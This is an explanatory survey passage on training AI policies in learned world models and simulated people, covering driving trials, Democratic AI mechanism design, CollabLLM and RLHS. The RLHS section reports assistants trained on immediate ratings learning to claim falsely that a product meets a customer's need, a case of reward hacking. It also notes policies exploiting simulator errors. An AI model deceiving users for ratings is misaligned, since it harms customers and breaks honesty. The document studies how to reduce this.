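The team also applied the method to a production driving system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of recordings. The method reduced collisions by up to 45.5% in over 10,000 simulated scenarios. The policy then drove a production car, the AITO M9, in Shanghai. It made two daytime runs on a 65 km route of urban motorways and elevated roads, and one night-time run on a 70 km route of urban and residential streets. The human driver never had to take over during these 200 km.

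This shows that the policy can drive on real roads, but not how safe it is. A car that needed help once every 67 km on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 200 km without any. The project's website gives no result for the original policy on the same routes, and that policy might have completed them too. The 45.5% reduction in collisions, measured against a control policy, comes from a simulator. Confirming it on the road would take enough driving for the original policy to have many collisions, so a team would probably have to count near misses instead.

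Other developers have published less about results on roads. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that training in a learned world model made a driving policy safer while keeping it competitive on efficiency. The tests used simulated scenes based on NAVSIM recordings. The same world model seems to have produced both the training and test scenes, so a policy that exploited the model's errors could do well in both. In *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026), the robotaxi company Pony.ai describes PonyWorld 2.0 as a virtual environment in which its driving software practises interactions with other road users. The company says it has been building this training system since 2020, but its account does not include results on the road.

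*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy that was trained in a learned world model and then ran in a real driver-assistance system. The researchers believe this is the first such case. The policy learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. As it drove in the model, a second network with information about future states predicted what a human driver would do next, and the policy learned to copy those predictions. Training without a reward avoids reward hacking, but it also gives the policy no direct way to become better than the people it copies.

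The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the whole area as early-stage. It points out that many world models produce images, whereas the training needs judgements about safety, progress and traffic rules. GPT-4o can check from a video whether a robot arm has put a carrot on a plate, but it is much harder to judge from a video whether a car left a cyclist enough room at a junction.

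### What the trials have in common

Almost all of the tasks are short. World-Gymnast's attempts last at most 40 steps, RISE looks about three seconds ahead, and World Engine's public test lasts four seconds. The balloon flights are the main exception, but their simulator was hand-built around real wind data. None of the trials with learned video models tested a policy on anything like an hour of household work, where small errors would have much longer to build up.

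Success is also easy to check, because it depends only on whether the eggplant is in the sink. Like the games, such tasks are a fair test of dynamics error but reveal little about evaluation error. A robot could scratch the sink or handle the eggplant roughly, and the trial would still count as a success.

Every trial with a learned video model started from a policy that could already do something useful. Yang and colleagues used 3,063 human demonstrations for the brick task alone. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a policy can learn a new skill from scratch inside a generated video.

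Finally, the published trials probably overrepresent successes. A team whose policy fails on the robot usually changes the model or the reward and tries again, and the paper then describes the version that worked. The failures that are published are mostly those of rival methods. In the RISE trials, for example, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on real attempts cut success at brick sorting from 35% to 10%. WMPO gained 17 points over imitation in its developers' tests, but 13 and 3 points on the two arms in the WoVR trials. The tasks and robots differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but a team adopting one of these methods should probably expect a smaller gain than the method's developers reported.

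## Policies trained on simulated people and tested with real people

People, unlike the objects a robot arm handles, learn how a policy treats them and change what they do, so recordings made under an old policy may be a poor guide to their behaviour under a new one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated economy called the AI Economist, in which one program learned to set taxes while simulated workers learned to earn income. The workers found ways to pay less tax, such as moving income from one year to the next. A model fitted to behaviour from before the tax would probably not have predicted this.

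A world model of people may also have to predict their approval, because approval is often part of the real objective. If the model predicts a person's rating wrongly, that is dynamics error. Relying on a correctly predicted rating is evaluation error when the rating doesn't reflect what the person gained.

### A sharing rule that players vote on

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to divide money in a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Every player puts some of their coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players.

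The trained policy competed with three hand-written rules. Suppose the richer player receives 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others receive 4 each and put in all 4. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2, which the rules divide as follows.

| Rule | Basis for each share | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal for everyone | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
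| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and players contributed less as the game went on. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin, which encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example contributes 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. In the experiments, richer players' contributions didn't grow under this rule, while poorer players quickly learned to contribute more.

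To build the simulated players, the researchers collected games from about 4,000 people and trained a network to imitate them. It predicts a player's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts so far. A separate formula, based on how people in these early games had voted, predicts whether a player will prefer rule A to rule B:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

Here d is how much more the fund pays the player under A than under B over the whole game, divided by the coins the player receives each round. A player who receives 4 coins a round and gets 4 more in total under A votes for A with 80% probability. A player who receives 10 coins a round would need 10 more for the same probability. The three poorer players' votes therefore take fewer coins to win.

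A reinforcement learner then searched for the division that won the most simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the hand-written rules in a simulated tournament. New groups of real people played one game under the trained rule and one under a competing rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The researchers added data from such games to the player model and repeated the process.

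| Rival | Votes for the trained rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The trained rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of their coins. Under the most unequal conditions, the trained rule won only 47% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.

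The comparison in the last row tests how much the model of behaviour matters. The "rational" players adjusted their contributions to raise their own earnings instead of imitating people. According to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they voted by the same formula as the other simulated players, so only the predicted contributions differed. The rule trained on them paid mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four players received the same number of coins, the two trained rules were about equally popular.

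Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Players preferred the trained rule to these human referees by 62% to 38%. The players didn't know which referee was a program, and some might have voted differently if they had. The researchers acknowledge that maximising votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding minority protections to the objective.

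### Keeping a shared pool from running out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) changed the objective from votes to earnings. Each round of the game, a planner hands out units from a pool of up to 200 to four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40%. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

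When the planner gave everyone equal amounts, players tended to return too little and the pool usually collapsed. When it gave players amounts proportional to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing and could never rejoin. No game under that rule ended with all four players active.

The planner trained on simulated players shared more equally when the pool was full. It also cut off players who returned nothing, typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. With real players, it produced about 150% higher total earnings and less inequality than the proportional rule. About 36% of these games ended with all four players active. Simulated and real games closely matched in earnings, inequality and the number of active players.

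The earlier preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes a further test of the simulated players. The researchers wrote a simple rule that resembled the trained planner. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, with

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the number of units in the pool. With 190 units, the rule divides 32% equally. With 150 units, it divides only 0.2% equally. The simulation predicted that this rule would do about as well as the trained planner, and with real players it did. The simulated players had never learned from games under this rule, though they had learned from games under fixed mixtures of its two parts, so the test wasn't far from their training data.

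A planner retrained on more data then earned slightly more than the simple rule, but players still preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. Total earnings therefore did not measure everything players cared about. The instructions may have partly caused this preference, since the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked in at least the first comparison.

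In a final experiment, new groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. People's adaptation to the policy helped in this case, but they had little time in three games of about 27 rounds to look for ways to exploit it.

### Scoring a reply by how the conversation continues

Language models that talk to people often learn from ratings of single replies. This favours a complete answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead simulate the next few turns, with a second language model playing the user, and score the whole conversation. The reward for a reply is

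E[ S + I − min(λ × length, 1) ]

where E is the average over simulated continuations. S measures success at the task, such as whether the final program works. I is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. Length counts the text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for it.

Suppose a user wants a program that splits a file into words but doesn't say what to do with punctuation. If the assistant guesses, the simulated conversations might average 0.3 for success and 0.4 for engagement, with a length penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.2. If it asks first, they might average 0.7 and 0.8 with a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 1.1. But even if asking left success at 0.3, the total would be 0.7, still higher than for guessing, so the reward can encourage unnecessary questions.

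Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, in this way. They tested several versions, and the table shows the one that scored highest for engagement in document and mathematics tasks with simulated users.

| Measure | Original model | Original told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
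| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement when writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported average gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the better of the other two columns. The 4-point rise in mathematics counts as a 32% gain, but it means solving 33 of 200 problems instead of 25, which could be chance. Engagement rose most, but the training directly rewarded it.

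The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM users rated their satisfaction 17.6% higher than users of the original model and spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of them gave their document one of the top scores, versus 39% for the original model. With only 60 or 70 people per assistant, that gap is about two standard errors. Some users liked being asked about things they had never considered. One complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given, a fault this reward could encourage.

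### Judging advice after its consequences

CollabLLM looks ahead only to the end of the conversation, but the value of advice may depend on what happens afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward an assistant for raising false hopes. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant claims that one model has it, the customer leaves happy and gives a high rating, while an honest answer may get a lower one.

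Their method delays the rating until a simulated customer has decided what to buy and a world model has revealed whether the product meets the customer's requirement. A rater then compares the assistant's answers. The assistant can affect the customer's expectations but not the television's simulated resolution, because the world model predicts the outcome independently of what the assistant said. The false claim now leads to a disappointed customer and a low rating. An inaccurate world model doesn't bring back the incentive to lie about a product, although the assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products that the model overrates.

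Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the ideal as the simulation covers more of the future. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, leaving out everything after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. The bound covers only the error from leaving out later consequences, not the error from predicting consequences wrongly.

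In the simulated shop, a customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with simulated consequences gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When a much smaller and less accurate model predicted the consequences, utility was still 0.12.

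The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who shopped for products with hidden features. Each person rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the time (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
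| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings in the first row hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to choose the more honest assistant. But a language model gave all the ratings during training, and the people in the test chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers. It is also easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as with career advice.

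### How simulated users differ from real ones

CollabLLM's simulated user was a language model told to play a person, which is the usual method. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of assistants that use software tools to help users. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, so the same simulator can both make the task too easy and rate the assistant too highly.

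*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. The simulators missed some common kinds of behaviour and produced others that real users did not show. The researchers took a first step towards narrowing the gap by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths.

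A policy trained with an unrealistic simulator may still learn something that works with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and the same model judges, and changed only the simulated user. It was either a language model told to play a person or the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots, taken from the WildChat dataset.

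Next, 283 people wrote with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. They chose the assistant trained with the role-played user over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fitted user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time.

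### Learning to suit the simulated person

An assistant may score well because it has adapted to one simulator's behavior. Suh and colleagues checked for this by pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the model judges' scores out of 100. The second fitted user was trained on conversations from a different period and with different chatbots.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with fitted user |
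|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-played user added 20 points when the assistant was tested with that same user, about 12 with the fitted users and nothing measurable with people. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-played user's unrealistic behaviour, which is so predictable that the assistant trains on only a narrow range of conversations. The fireball experiment had a similar problem at low temperature, when the monsters never fired.

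Unrealistic simulated users probably aren't the whole explanation. If they were, a 12-point gain with more realistic ones should have brought at least some gain with people. The judges may also have rewarded qualities that people don't care about, which would be evaluation error. The two results aren't strictly comparable, though, because the human study covered only three kinds of writing and the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

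CollabLLM, by contrast, did better with people after training with a role-played user. Its reward differed from Suh and colleagues' in having separate terms for task success and length. The tests differed too. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant and rated the result at the end, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants compared two replies at every turn. People comparing replies may prefer a finished draft to a useful question, even if the question leads to a better document. The two studies therefore don't settle whether role-played users are good enough for training.

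Making the role-played user more realistic improved the assistant trained with it, but not to the level reached with the fitted user. On a separate test built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-played user beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 60%, and assigning personalities such as "impatient" raised it to 61%, compared with 68% for the assistant trained with the fitted user. Using a larger language model to role-play the user brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fitted user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68% to 75%.

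Even a simulated user fitted to recorded conversations can become unrealistic during training, because the assistant starts to say things that nobody in the recordings had to answer. Suh and colleagues suggest short simulations that branch off from real conversations, simulators that measure their own uncertainty, and regular retraining. The Democratic AI team retrained its simulated players on games played under earlier versions of the trained rule. Yang recommends using data from real interactions to improve both the world model and the policy.

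Training with real users would remove errors in predicting their behaviour, but the policy would still have an incentive to please them during the conversation. Liang and colleagues believe that existing shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, learn from ratings of the conversation rather than of the purchase. Real customers could rate the purchase after using the product, but the developer would have to wait for those ratings, and some customers would be harmed by bad advice.
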